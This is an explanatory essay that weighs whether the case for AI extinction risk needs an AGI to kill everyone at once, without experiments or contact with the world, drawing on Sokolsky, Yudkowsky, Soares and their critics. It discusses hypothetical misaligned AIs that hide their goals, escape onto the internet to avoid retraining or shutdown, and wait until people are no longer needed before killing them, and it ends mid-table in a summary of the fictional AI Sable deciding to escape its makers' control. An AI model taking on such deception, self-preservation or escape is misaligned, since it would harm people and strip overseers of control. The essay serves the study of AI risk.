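# Does the case for AI extinction risk require that AGI kill everyone immediately, without experiments or contact with the world?

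## What the claim says

One objection to the case for human extinction from artificial intelligence is that the case works only if a newly built AI could kill everyone immediately, without running experiments and without dealing with the outside world. It became a debate in June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. A week later Nikita Sokolsky replied on the web forum LessWrong with *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?*

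### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its next chemistry experiment. Writers define AGI differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines it as any system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the extinction case, grants that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, might already be AGI on some definitions. It therefore uses the term "STEM-level AGI" for a system with the cognitive abilities to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. The choice of definition matters because it determines when AGI is created, and so when a prediction that AGI will kill everyone immediately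 can be tested. If GPT-4 counts as AGI, that prediction has already failed.

Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its lead over them would be like a chess engine's lead over a world champion, but would extend to fields such as physics, persuasion and military planning. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that what matters is the system being very good at tasks that help in gaining power. The idea therefore does not depend on intelligence being one measurable thing.

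A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. For example, an AI might match a good AI researcher in March and outclass every laboratory in the world by June. The usual argument for expecting a fast takeoff is that AIs able to do AI research would build better AIs, which would build better ones still. That argument doesn't establish how quickly this would happen. Bales and colleagues set out the philosopher David Chalmers's version, in which each stage comes "soon after" the one before, with no figure given. They add that turning a 10% gain in intelligence into a 10% gain in the ability to design AIs could take years of uncertain trial and error. So AIs might improve themselves without a fast takeoff.

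A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Small cases already exist. Designers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. But misalignment comes in degrees, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a deliberately silly example of a mild case, in which an AI places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the way the extinction case supposes, an AI would have to care far too little about humanity's fate, or want something else so badly that humanity's fate hardly counted. Thorstad doubts that examples like the boat race give much reason to expect misalignment that severe.

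The remaining three terms refer to outcomes, and people easily confuse them. Takeover means that AIs deliberately seize power that humans cannot take back. The nearest human parallel is a military coup. For example, AIs that run a country's communications and weapons could permanently lock its officials out. Disempowerment means that humans can no longer steer what happens to them, whether or not anyone seized power. People whom AIs feed, house and govern are disempowered if they cannot change the arrangement, even if they live well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also allow that humanity could permanently lose its influence but survive and remain prosperous. Extinction means that every human dies, so a catastrophe that left ten thousand people alive in New Zealand would not count.

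The terms used in arguments about AI risk often cover more than human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that humanity fails to "survive" if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically over thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They exclude the milder case in which AIs hold political control but allow people a good deal of personal freedom. The conclusion of Leonard Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* is about permanent disempowerment, with extinction as an example. An argument for disempowerment can succeed without establishing whether anyone dies.

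### Three claims in one

According to the objection, people who fear extinction from AI hold three separate beliefs: that AGI would kill everyone as soon as it was created, that it would need no experiments to do so, and that it would need no contact with the world.

"Experiments" here means physical trial and error, in which someone builds a thing, watches it fail and changes it. "Contact" here means the AI's dealings with the world before it attacks, such as using the internet, spending money, talking to an engineer or controlling a robot arm. It excludes the attack itself, because no AI could kill people without some contact with the world.

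In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, the AI is in contact with the world throughout but needs no trial and error, which shows that the three conditions need not hold together. In the passage that Sokolsky quotes, the AI emails orders to commercial laboratories and persuades a person to do its bench work, and no batch fails. Sokolsky objects to the missing trial and error. The objection that a computer program cannot touch anything would not apply to this passage, because the AI acts through other people.

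Other combinations are easy to construct. Suppose that a company has already given its AI an automated laboratory, and that the tests it needs take hours. Such an AI could run thousands of experiments and still be ready within weeks. Or suppose that an AI does its work faithfully for fifteen years while firms build robots and automated factories for their own commercial reasons, and then turns the machines on their owners. This is slow, and it involves no experiments by the AI, because people did all the trial and error themselves. There are also routes that need no new technology. One that Sokolsky considers is tricking a nuclear power into believing that its enemy is about to launch. A false alarm has to reach somebody, so the AI needs contact, but the weapons have existed for decades and the whole affair could be over in a day. (He answers that humans can blunder into nuclear war without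 an AI's help, so AGI would raise that risk only somewhat. Whether such a war would kill everyone is a separate matter.)

Of the three conditions, only those about experiments and contact are linked. A physical experiment is a kind of contact, so an AI that needed no contact would need no experiments either. But an AI might need a great deal of contact, to buy things or to win people over, without ever having to test anything. It would not have to break out of its computer to get that contact, since people give it willingly. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, an assistant whose developers gave the model behind ChatGPT access to the internet.

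Proponents, too, treat the worries as distinct. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists questions that the chapter answers. One is how an AI could threaten anyone while "stuck inside a computer." Another is whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

### What "immediately" can mean

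"Immediately" might describe any of three periods between when an AI is built and when the last human dies.

The first period runs from the AI's creation to the point at which it could kill everyone if it tried. A highly intelligent system with no laboratory, no factory and nobody to carry out its instructions has not reached that point. If it needs decades to acquire the means to act, those decades count as part of this period. A fast takeoff would shorten the period only to the extent that intelligence is what the AI lacks.

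The next interval, between the AI gaining that ability and attacking, could be zero. It could also be long if the AI gains by waiting or runs little risk of anyone switching it off. From the outside, a waiting AI might look just like a safe one because, as Thorstad remarks, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing them.

The last stretch is the time from the start of the attack to the final death. Yudkowsky's most quoted image, of everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second, describes only this stretch. Sokolsky reads Yudkowsky's list as implying a short time from AGI to extinction, but notes that Yudkowsky gives no explicit timeline. The last stretch need not be short either. People live on every continent and in very different circumstances, and Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an argument for extinction has to explain why the survivors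 of a disaster would fail to adapt.

"Immediately" can describe how quickly an AI kills everyone once it attacks or how soon extinction follows the AI's creation. Suppose a company builds an AGI in 2030, the AI acquires the means to kill everyone in 2045, it attacks in 2047, and the last person dies a week later. The killing is almost immediate, but extinction comes seventeen years after the AI was built, and for the first fifteen of those years the AI could not have caused it.

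Published arguments differ just as widely in the time they allow. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* claims that humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, and plausibly within three months or a year. It defines "invention" as the first moment when a developer correctly recognizes that it can build a working system within a year, so these periods may start before the system exists. Dung's deadline is 2100. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad restates, set his at 2070, and Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. These last three limits cover the whole sequence of events, including the building of the AI, and they reveal little about how quickly one event would follow another. If humans lose their influence gradually and nobody attacks, the second and third stretches never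 begin.

### When an argument requires a premise

An argument requires a premise if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. For example, if the last train leaves at 11:00 and Maria will reach the station at 11:20, she will miss the train. This argument requires the premise about Maria's arrival, because we can't conclude from the departure time alone that she will miss the train.

Other premises only make a conclusion more probable. Suppose a doctor suspects flu because a patient has a fever and a cough, and half the people at her school have flu. If the cough turns out to be a long-standing smoker's cough, flu becomes somewhat less likely, but the doctor still has good reason to suspect it.

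The test is easy to misapply. Striking out a premise means arguing without it, not asserting its opposite. If the argument then fails, its conclusion may still be true. Maria, for example, could miss her train because she fell asleep on the platform. People can also mistake a strong premise for a required one. The argument about the train only needs her to arrive after eleven, not at twenty past. Likewise, an argument for extinction might need an AI to become able to kill everyone before people can stop it, but not to have that ability on its first day.

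Carlsmith's argument is built out of required premises. In Thorstad's restatement there are six:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AIs that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
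5. The problem will grow until humanity is wholly disempowered.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Critics need to refute only one of the argument's six premises. Some doubt that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070. Thorstad disputes the step from power being useful to an agent pursuing it. He observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. The argument requires all six premises, so if one has an even chance of being true, the argument alone cannot give its conclusion more than an even chance, however certain the other five are.

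Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how humanity might survive. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one of these premises to fail. The first would fail if scientific obstacles or a worldwide ban kept AI from becoming extremely powerful, and the second if such systems had harmless goals or if people could reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. This works because the argument is broad enough to cover many routes to disaster. If a premise of a narrower argument fails, that rules out fewer of them. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that one pathway, but the others still need to be examined.

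The proponent who wrote the structured argument says that nobody he knows of came to expect ruin through a crisp deduction. The belief is an update on many lines of evidence, and he laid it out as premises only to organize the discussion. Speed can therefore matter a great deal without being required. He says much of the difficulty comes from time pressure, and that with decades to work on AGI before a catastrophe, people could try things, fail and try again. On his account, the danger would shrink without speed, though this doesn't settle whether it would disappear. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* similarly sets aside the more science-fictional routes to power, reasons only from an AI's fast reactions, perfect memory and better planning, and still finds "plenty of risk".

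An argument can also depend on a premise it never states. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book counts three premises that the book states and two more that it relies on but barely defends. Sokolsky makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky's list, writing that its "one unstated assumption" is that the AI will carry out its plan without much trial and error. He may be right that the list makes this assumption and that the assumption is false. To find out whether the case for extinction risk requires it, one has to drop the assumption, grant that the AI would need years of experiments and human help, and see whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining premises.

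## The critics' case that killing everyone takes years of trial and error

In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky, like Yudkowsky, expects AGI to arrive, to become far more intelligent than people, and quite possibly to want things that no human would understand. But he objects to the engineering in Yudkowsky's illustration of how AGI could kill everyone. In that illustration, the AI has to design proteins that form a microscopic factory, and fit the design to the equipment that commercial laboratories own. It also has to design artificial bacteria that the factory can build, that run on sunlight and that can kill everyone. Nobody has made anything like the factory or the bacteria, and Sokolsky doesn't believe that even a superb designer would get them right without failed attempts first.

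His argument has four premises:

1. A reliable way of killing everyone would take new technology, and nobody develops new technology without physical trial and error.
2. Until robots are good enough, an AI has to do its physical work through human hands.
3. Comparable inventions took people decades.
4. An AI that killed people early would destroy the supply chain that keeps it running, so an AI that wants to survive would wait.

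He concludes that an AGI would need at least 30 years before it could safely get rid of people.

### Why intelligence would not be enough

Sokolsky grants that an AGI might outthink all eight billion humans combined, and that it would not sleep, take vacations or lose time coordinating with colleagues. But it would run on computers that cannot move. If a test requires mixing two solutions and keeping them warm overnight, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait until morning for the result.

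An AGI could avoid waiting for experiments if it could calculate their results. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that in 2020 predicted the shapes of proteins better than any earlier program. Sokolsky replies that AlphaFold 2 gave one stable shape per protein, although real proteins change shape with their surroundings, and that it could not handle several proteins bound together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can. He thinks designing a working protein factory without experiments is still a huge leap from predicting simple structures.

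A commenter who writes as anonymousaisafety argues more generally that accurate simulation takes time, even when we know the laws of physics. Nvidia had a machine-learning tool that cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds, with 94% accuracy. Engineers would welcome that for everyday work, but they would still run the slow version before sending anything to a factory. Another commenter answers that an AI could choose designs that are easy to predict and leave itself a margin. For example, if it isn't sure how much energy will break a chemical bond, it can apply 10% more than it expects to need. It seems right that a designer can reduce trial and error by choosing a cautious design, but nobody in the exchange shows that such a design exists for a self-replicating machine.

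*The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason to expect failures. It argues that developers remove the flaws that hurt an AI at its job and leave the others, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never affected his chess. An AGI would then be worst at tasks its makers never intended, such as conquering the planet. This argument is weaker if the AGI's job teaches it skills useful for conquest, and developers may well train AIs in strategic planning, persuasion and computer security.

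### The historical cases

To estimate the delay, Sokolsky looks at how fast people have built things. He starts with a list of famously quick projects that Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, keeps online. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days. Apple took the iPod from first designs to the stores in 290. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Sokolsky sets all of these aside, because each built on decades of earlier work. For inventions that had little to build on, he gives much longer times:

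| Technology | Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | The Wright brothers begin work | First mass-manufactured airplane | 27 |
| Submarine | *Nautilus*, 1800 | *Hunley*, able to sink a warship, 1863 | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis, 1984 | Mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED | Experimental device | Useful commercial lighting | At least 30 |
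| Digital photography | Early digital photography | Cheaper and better than film | About 30 |

The mRNA vaccine belongs to both groups, because the method took 36 years to develop, but a vaccine against a new virus then took 45 days. So the delay depends heavily on whether an AI's weapon would be a new kind of thing or a new version of something that already exists. Sokolsky groups the artificial bacteria with the Wright brothers' work, which is hard to dispute. He seems to expect a similar delay for an engineered virus, but that comparison is much weaker because biologists already know how to modify viruses.

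Commenters also question the dates. One would count 15 years for airplanes instead of 27, because 200,000 of them served in the First World War, 15 years after the Wrights first flew. (Sokolsky's figure includes the four years the brothers spent on their prototype. Adding those to the commenter's count gives about 19.) Another asks why the count for the atomic bomb starts with relativity. Nobody was trying to build a bomb in 1905, and scientists didn't discover nuclear fission until late 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. The same commenter wonders how much of the 36 years for mRNA vaccines passed while people had an idea and no use for it.

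Sokolsky's table gives the total time that each invention took, including the years when people lacked money, interest or a good idea. His argument depends on how much of that time was due to the slowness of physical work, since he accepts that an AI would be far better than people at the thinking. But his cases don't separate physical work from thinking, and he applies the human figure to the AI without reducing it.

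One commenter agrees that an AGI would need many failed attempts to invent something important, but isn't sure it would have to be as slow as humans. Secrecy might slow it down, but with willing human help, the commenter would expect it to do research significantly faster than humans. A company that trusted its AI could give it fifty laboratories and let it run fifty tests at a time. This reply is especially strong against Sokolsky because he predicts that the AGI will take 30 years even with people cooperating.

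Someone else expects people to build fully automated factories and capable robots before AGI arrives. If so, much of the 30 years would pass before the AGI existed.

One commenter who shares most of Sokolsky's complaints about magical nanotechnology still rejects his conclusion. The commenter doubts that humanity would survive more than a year after the release of an AGI that could plan and reason as well as most accountants, even without "FOOM", the forum's word for an extremely fast takeoff. The commenter promised a long explanation and said it was about 45% written, but it never appeared in the thread, and another user later noticed that the account seemed to be gone. The comment shows that some people who expect extinction do not rely on a fast takeoff, but it gives no reason to believe the one-year figure.

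None of the replies supports a firm estimate of its own. They do make it hard to treat 30 years as a minimum.

### The pencil

Sokolsky's remaining premise is about what an AI would lose by attacking early. He borrows from *I, Pencil*, a pamphlet about what it takes to make a pencil. Loggers need saws, trucks and rope. Railroads carry the wood to a factory, which needs electricity. The graphite comes from Sri Lanka, the rubber from Indonesia and the lacquer from castor beans. By Sokolsky's count, the supply chain employs tens of millions of people.

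The computers that an AI runs on are hard to make, and they need people to supply power and replace broken parts. An AI that wanted to survive without people would first need robots to do that work, and robots were still poor when Sokolsky wrote in 2022. Boston Dynamics' doglike robots ran for 90 minutes on a battery. No factory ran entirely without people, and even a highly automated one needed someone to adjust it physically before it could make a different product. Sokolsky predicts that an AGI would need at least 30 years of effort before it could comfortably rely on robots. Until then, a failed attack might turn people against every machine capable of running it.

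Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would recognize that it depends on people, as people depend on plants for oxygen. This argument holds only while that dependence lasts. They accept that a fully automated economy would end it, but are reassured because they think such an economy is far away.

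A commenter under Sokolsky's post objects that a misaligned AI might not be able to afford to wait. Suppose it expects its developers to shut it down or reprogram it. It would then be certain to fail at its goals, whereas if it attacked and tried to rebuild the economy from the remains, it would have some chance. Another replies that it could not rebuild anything with its own data centers and chip factories out of action. Both may be right. The dependence on people gives an AI a strong reason to be patient, but a reason can be outweighed, and an AI with little to lose might take a bad gamble. (An AI indifferent to its own survival would have no such reason at all, though Sokolsky thinks that developing new weapons would still take it decades.)

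### What the argument denies

Sokolsky ends his post by writing that Yudkowsky is wrong only about how hard it would be for an AGI to become independent of the human race. He thinks that in the long term Yudkowsky's "predictions will likely come true," so the post is not a case against extinction risk.

In Sokolsky's timeline, AGI appears around 2040. For a few years it coexists peacefully with people, and everyone decides that it is perfectly safe and mocks the researchers who warned about it. The AGI then spends at least 30 years persuading people to let it run the world's supply chains and carry out complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards. Once it no longer needs people, it destroys them.

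So he denies that an AGI could kill everyone and keep itself running within roughly its first three decades, but he does not deny that it would want to or that it would eventually succeed. The delay comes entirely before the AI can manage without people, and the killing itself could still take only a second. His AGI also has more contact with the world than Yudkowsky's, since it needs decades of dealings with people rather than a few emails and one helper.

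### Critics who aim at immediate doom

Other critics describe the view they oppose as a claim about speed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a 2023 TIME interview (*Yann LeCun*) that "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" believe a superintelligent system with a slight mistake in it would take over as soon as someone turned it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people on board without any tests, and hoping it didn't blow up. He said real engineers would never do that, and that making airliners very safe took decades of careful work.

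LeCun and Sokolsky both appeal to trial and error, but Sokolsky argues that an AI would need it to become dangerous, while LeCun argues that human engineers use it to make AI safe. Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might need 30 years of experiments to build a weapon while engineers learned nothing useful about its goals, for example because it behaved well the whole time. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's comparison with aviation, pointing out that thousands of passengers died in the process that made flying safe.

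*Why I don't believe in doom*, a post on LessWrong, argues against the belief that the first AGI means doom within "days/weeks/months". Its author compares killing everyone quickly to beating AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, at Go after giving it a 20-stone head start. Perhaps no amount of intelligence would be enough, the author argues, and every plan has many parts that can go wrong. An AGI would know that too, so it might wait for years. A commenter responded with a 14-step plan in which an AGI designs a deadly virus on its first day and releases it within weeks. Another called this magical thinking and put the chance of the design step going wrong at 99.999%. Neither the timeline nor the probability rests on evidence, but the second commenter does offer a reason to doubt the plan, saying that humans are nowhere near able to design such a virus without testing it.

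Another LessWrong post, *We will be around in 30 years*, accepts that AGI will come soon, will be extremely powerful, and might kill large numbers of people. It rejects only the specific claim that within 10 to 20 years a single AGI will kill all humans so quickly that they cannot respond. That claim is false if any part of it is false. For example, if several AIs killed everyone over a decade, the author would have been right to reject the claim, but the post's title could still turn out to be wrong.

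A commenter under that post says that nobody believes in immediate doom, not even Yudkowsky. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a weak AGI that doesn't kill them, but that this wouldn't stop someone from building a stronger one that does. The critics do have some basis for attributing the belief to their opponents, since the structured argument for AGI ruin treats three months as plausible and Yudkowsky's own illustration is easy to read as a case of immediate doom.

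Critics can also question the speed of self-improvement. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes two prominent publications of that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as depending on an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. The intelligence explosion is the self-improvement behind a fast takeoff. Sokolsky, however, allows that an AGI would rapidly become far more intelligent than any human, even if its progress later slowed, and he still arrives at his figure of 30 years.

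### From "not quickly" to "not at all"

Suppose that Sokolsky is right in every detail, and that an AGI built in 2040 cannot do without people until 2070. Nothing follows yet about whether anyone will be alive in 2080. To conclude that there is no serious risk of extinction, a critic needs at least two more premises:

5. During the delay, people would notice that the AI was dangerous.
6. They would then use the remaining time well, by correcting the AI, containing it or shutting it down while it still needed them.

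Both are false in Sokolsky's own timeline, where people notice nothing and spend the 30 years building the robots and supply chains that the AGI lacks. He suggests in his last lines that humanity might save itself by managing an AGI's dealings with the physical world more carefully, but he offers this as a hope, and his four premises don't support it.

*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that LeCun told a press event in Paris that AI would run in a data center with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." His remark assumes that people would realize the AI was unsafe (premise 5) and would then not build it (premise 6). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the same assumptions in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI driving them to extinction and turn off the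 computers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this reasoning as an argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and perhaps hand over weapons, and they could intervene at each point. The argument concludes that people are able to prevent the disaster, but they may not use that ability, just as many smokers who are able to quit never do. According to the paper, the most promising checkpoint is the one before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it depends on people recognizing a dangerous AI in advance and cooperating to prohibit it.

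*Why I don't believe in doom* argues that having two years instead of two weeks would matter a great deal, because people could use the time to build other AGIs and put them to work on safety. Its author doesn't know how to make those AGIs cooperate and suggests having them compete with one another. A commenter wonders whether making AIs safe might take longer than planning to kill everyone, in which case a longer delay would not be enough. The author replies that nobody has shown that it would.

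The critics' argument requires both that people would notice and that they would then act well. If a critic gave each step an 80% chance, there would still be a 36% chance that the delay achieved nothing. That is too large to ignore, even though the chance of extinction would be lower because the AI might never have wanted to harm anyone.

A third assumption is that an AI acting on its own is the only danger. Nielsen (2025) thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He worries more about the power such systems would give their users, and about how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies. Sokolsky's argument gives little reassurance about this, because people who want to build a weapon already have hands and laboratories and can do the trial and error themselves.

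## Takeover by a single superintelligence

The illustration that Sokolsky attacks is only part of item 2 in Yudkowsky's 2022 list of more than forty items. Yudkowsky claims in item 1 that AI will not stop at human ability, in item 2 that a sufficiently intelligent AI could overpower humanity, and in item 3 that people will get only one chance to build such an AI correctly. Critics have mostly argued about the illustration, but Yudkowsky sees most of the danger in item 3.

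### What the illustration shows

In item 2, Yudkowsky claims that a mind with enough cognitive power and a reasonably good channel for influencing the world will have little difficulty acquiring overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. He therefore makes contact with the world a condition of the takeover. In his illustration, the channel consists of emailed orders and a human helper, and the AI could not get past the first step without them.

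In Yudkowsky's scenario, everyone dies "within the same second" only because the AI's weapon has already copied itself, spread around the world and stayed hidden until a set time. He doesn't say how long that would take.

Yudkowsky calls the illustration a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and probably something better. Showing that this route would fail therefore does not refute item 2, but Yudkowsky would then need another reason to believe that a workable route exists.

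In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as Steven Adler's review explains, Yudkowsky and Soares argue by comparison with chess. Nobody can predict the moves with which Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat an amateur, but everybody can predict that it will win. In the same way, they claim to know how a conflict with a superintelligence would end, but not when it would happen or by what steps. A weakness of the comparison is that our confidence in Stockfish comes from its many wins against people, in games where both sides start with the same pieces. We have no such record for a superintelligence, which would start without hands or factories.

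### The first critical try

Yudkowsky attributes "practically all of the real lethality" to what he calls the first critical try, the first time people run an AI able to kill everyone. If they make a mistake on that try, they can't correct it afterward. He doesn't think alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is impossible. He thinks that if people could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world, they would find out within a century which ideas worked.

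Suppose one company's AI goes from harmless to capable of killing everyone in a week, and another's takes ten years. The slower company can run many more tests and rethink its methods many times. But each company will reach a first day on which its AI would succeed if it attacked, and all its earlier tests will have been on an AI that was too weak to succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to raising a dragon in a city. Even if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, its owners have to use its behavior while it is small to predict how it will behave once it can burn the city down.

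An AI might behave differently at that point because it would have an option it never had before. The book's online resources, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the example of a co-worker, Bob, whom you are considering making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so he would have good reason to behave. You would learn more about Bob's habits from a longer trial, but you still wouldn't see how he behaves when he commands an army.

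Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. However long they test, engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere. If they have failed to anticipate something, it may crash, as the Mars Polar Lander seems to have done. A space agency can then spend a few years and some hundreds of millions of dollars on another attempt, but nobody could try again after a superintelligence had killed everyone.

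More time would still help. Some spacecraft land safely on the first attempt because their engineers understand the physics well enough to predict conditions they have never tested. Ten years of research might give AI developers a similar understanding, but a week almost certainly would not. Yudkowsky writes that people would be in terrible danger if they had a deadline but unlimited safe retries, and also if they had unlimited time but only one critical try. On his account, slower progress would ease the time limit but leave the danger of having only one try.

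Clara Collier disagrees in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book. She argues that if AI progress is slow and continuous, or even fairly fast and continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* with the example of an asteroid detected so late that people can try to deflect it only once. Earlier space missions would have taught them a great deal, but if the attempt failed, everyone would die. Harms seems right that practice on weaker systems doesn't give people a second try at the dangerous one. But the single try can be easy if the weaker systems resemble the dangerous one closely enough.

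The critical try might also begin long before an AI could kill anyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build a smarter AI on hacked computers. Its makers might then be unable to retrain it or switch it off, even if it needed many more years to acquire a weapon. Adler thinks a misaligned superintelligence could spread across the internet like a virus, and he reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee also expects an AI to escape like this at some point. Lee is skeptical of catastrophic risk, however, and doubts that the AI could go on to cause extinction.

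This affects how useful Sokolsky's 30 years would be. If an AGI built in 2040 stays on its maker's computers, people would have most of the time until 2070 to correct its goals. If it copies itself to thousands of other computers in its first month, people's chance to retrain it ends in 2040, even though nobody dies until 2070. They could still shut down the data centers it runs on, but only at enormous cost and only if they knew they had to.

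One possible answer is to detect a misaligned AI and switch it off before it can escape. Adler objects that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time it mattered, though he is torn, because it feels as if some such scheme should make people safer. His doubt about the objection seems reasonable. If a company has several safeguards that fail for different reasons, one of them can fail on the critical day without disaster, although the safeguards together still have to work on the first try.

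### Where the argument relies on speed

In item 1, Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He infers that AI is not limited by human ability or by how fast humans learn. He concludes, more cautiously than critics sometimes suggest, that events will not naturally happen on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. This doesn't rule out events happening slowly.

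Others at MIRI have made stronger claims. One, in the structured argument for AGI ruin, expects STEM-level AGI to far outperform human intelligence immediately or very quickly. Evolution never selected human brains for science, and most people can barely multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Engineers can design an AI specifically for such work and give it more computers. Any one of these advantages might be enough to put AI far ahead, so AI would stay near the human level only if none of them mattered much. This is a good reason to expect AI to pass human ability eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it soon, since engineers might need ten years to exploit even a decisive advantage.

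MIRI staff have also claimed that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and even telling whether a picture contains a dog. A defender conceded that the wording was exaggerated and suggested a milder version, in which human professionals usually lose the ability to compete within a handful of years after AI becomes competitive with them.

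The milder claim allows for a period when AIs of roughly human ability are common but superintelligence doesn't yet exist. People could use those AIs for safety research and study how they go wrong. One critic who takes the danger seriously judged that three years of this would make a takeover about a third as likely. That figure is only an opinion, since the critic published no calculation, but it illustrates how much the risk could depend on how quickly AI surpasses human ability.

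Collier notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and that they have spent plenty of time there. This is some evidence against his picture of rapid AI progress, though it doesn't rule out a sudden advance later, once AIs can do most AI research themselves.

*Foom and Doom 1* defends a newer version of the claim. It argues that a future kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from being relevant at all to being superintelligent, which thirty researchers could do in a year. Its main reason is that intelligence has a fairly simple core, so an AI of this kind would hardly be useful until its designers had found nearly all of it. *AI 2027*, by contrast, estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* objects that a 30-page guide could explain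 the core of today's language models, yet people took many years to develop them. This shows that a simple idea can be slow to find, but it doesn't settle how much work would remain after the new kind of AI had become useful, which is what the essay estimates.

Yudkowsky also relies on speed when he claims that a much smarter mind would need less evidence than people do. He appeals to a mathematical limit on learning, which is that one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the probability a reasoner has spread over competing hypotheses. An ideal reasoner could find the right one of 1,024 equally likely theories with ten well-chosen questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With twenty questions, it could choose among about a million. Human scientists need far more evidence than that, so an AI has a lot of room to do better.

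But the limit is on how well any mind could learn, and gives no reason to think a particular AI would come close to it. The AI would also have to get its questions answered, and Sokolsky's point about slow experiments still applies there. AlphaZero also learned by trial and error. It could play an enormous number of practice games in a day because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. So the mathematics supports the idea that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people, but not that it would need none.

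If all these claims about speed are wrong, people will have longer to prepare and an AI will need longer to build a weapon, but there will still be a first critical try. Harms says that an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome even if AI improves fairly slowly. Collier had called the explosion essential to the book. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew her most extreme wording but still argued that the book's scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

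They disagree partly about how strong a conclusion the argument has to support. Collier complains that without such a jump, it is hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. That seems right, since more time gives people more ways to prevent extinction. But an argument for a one-in-five chance of extinction would not need the jump, because people could still fail even if progress were slow.

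### The story of Sable

Chapters 7 to 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company, Galvanic. The stages and times below come from SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

| Stage | Time | What Sable still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Galvanic tests Sable on hard mathematics, and Sable decides to escape its control | 16 hours | Galvanic's 200,000 chips, and engineers who will train it further on its own work |
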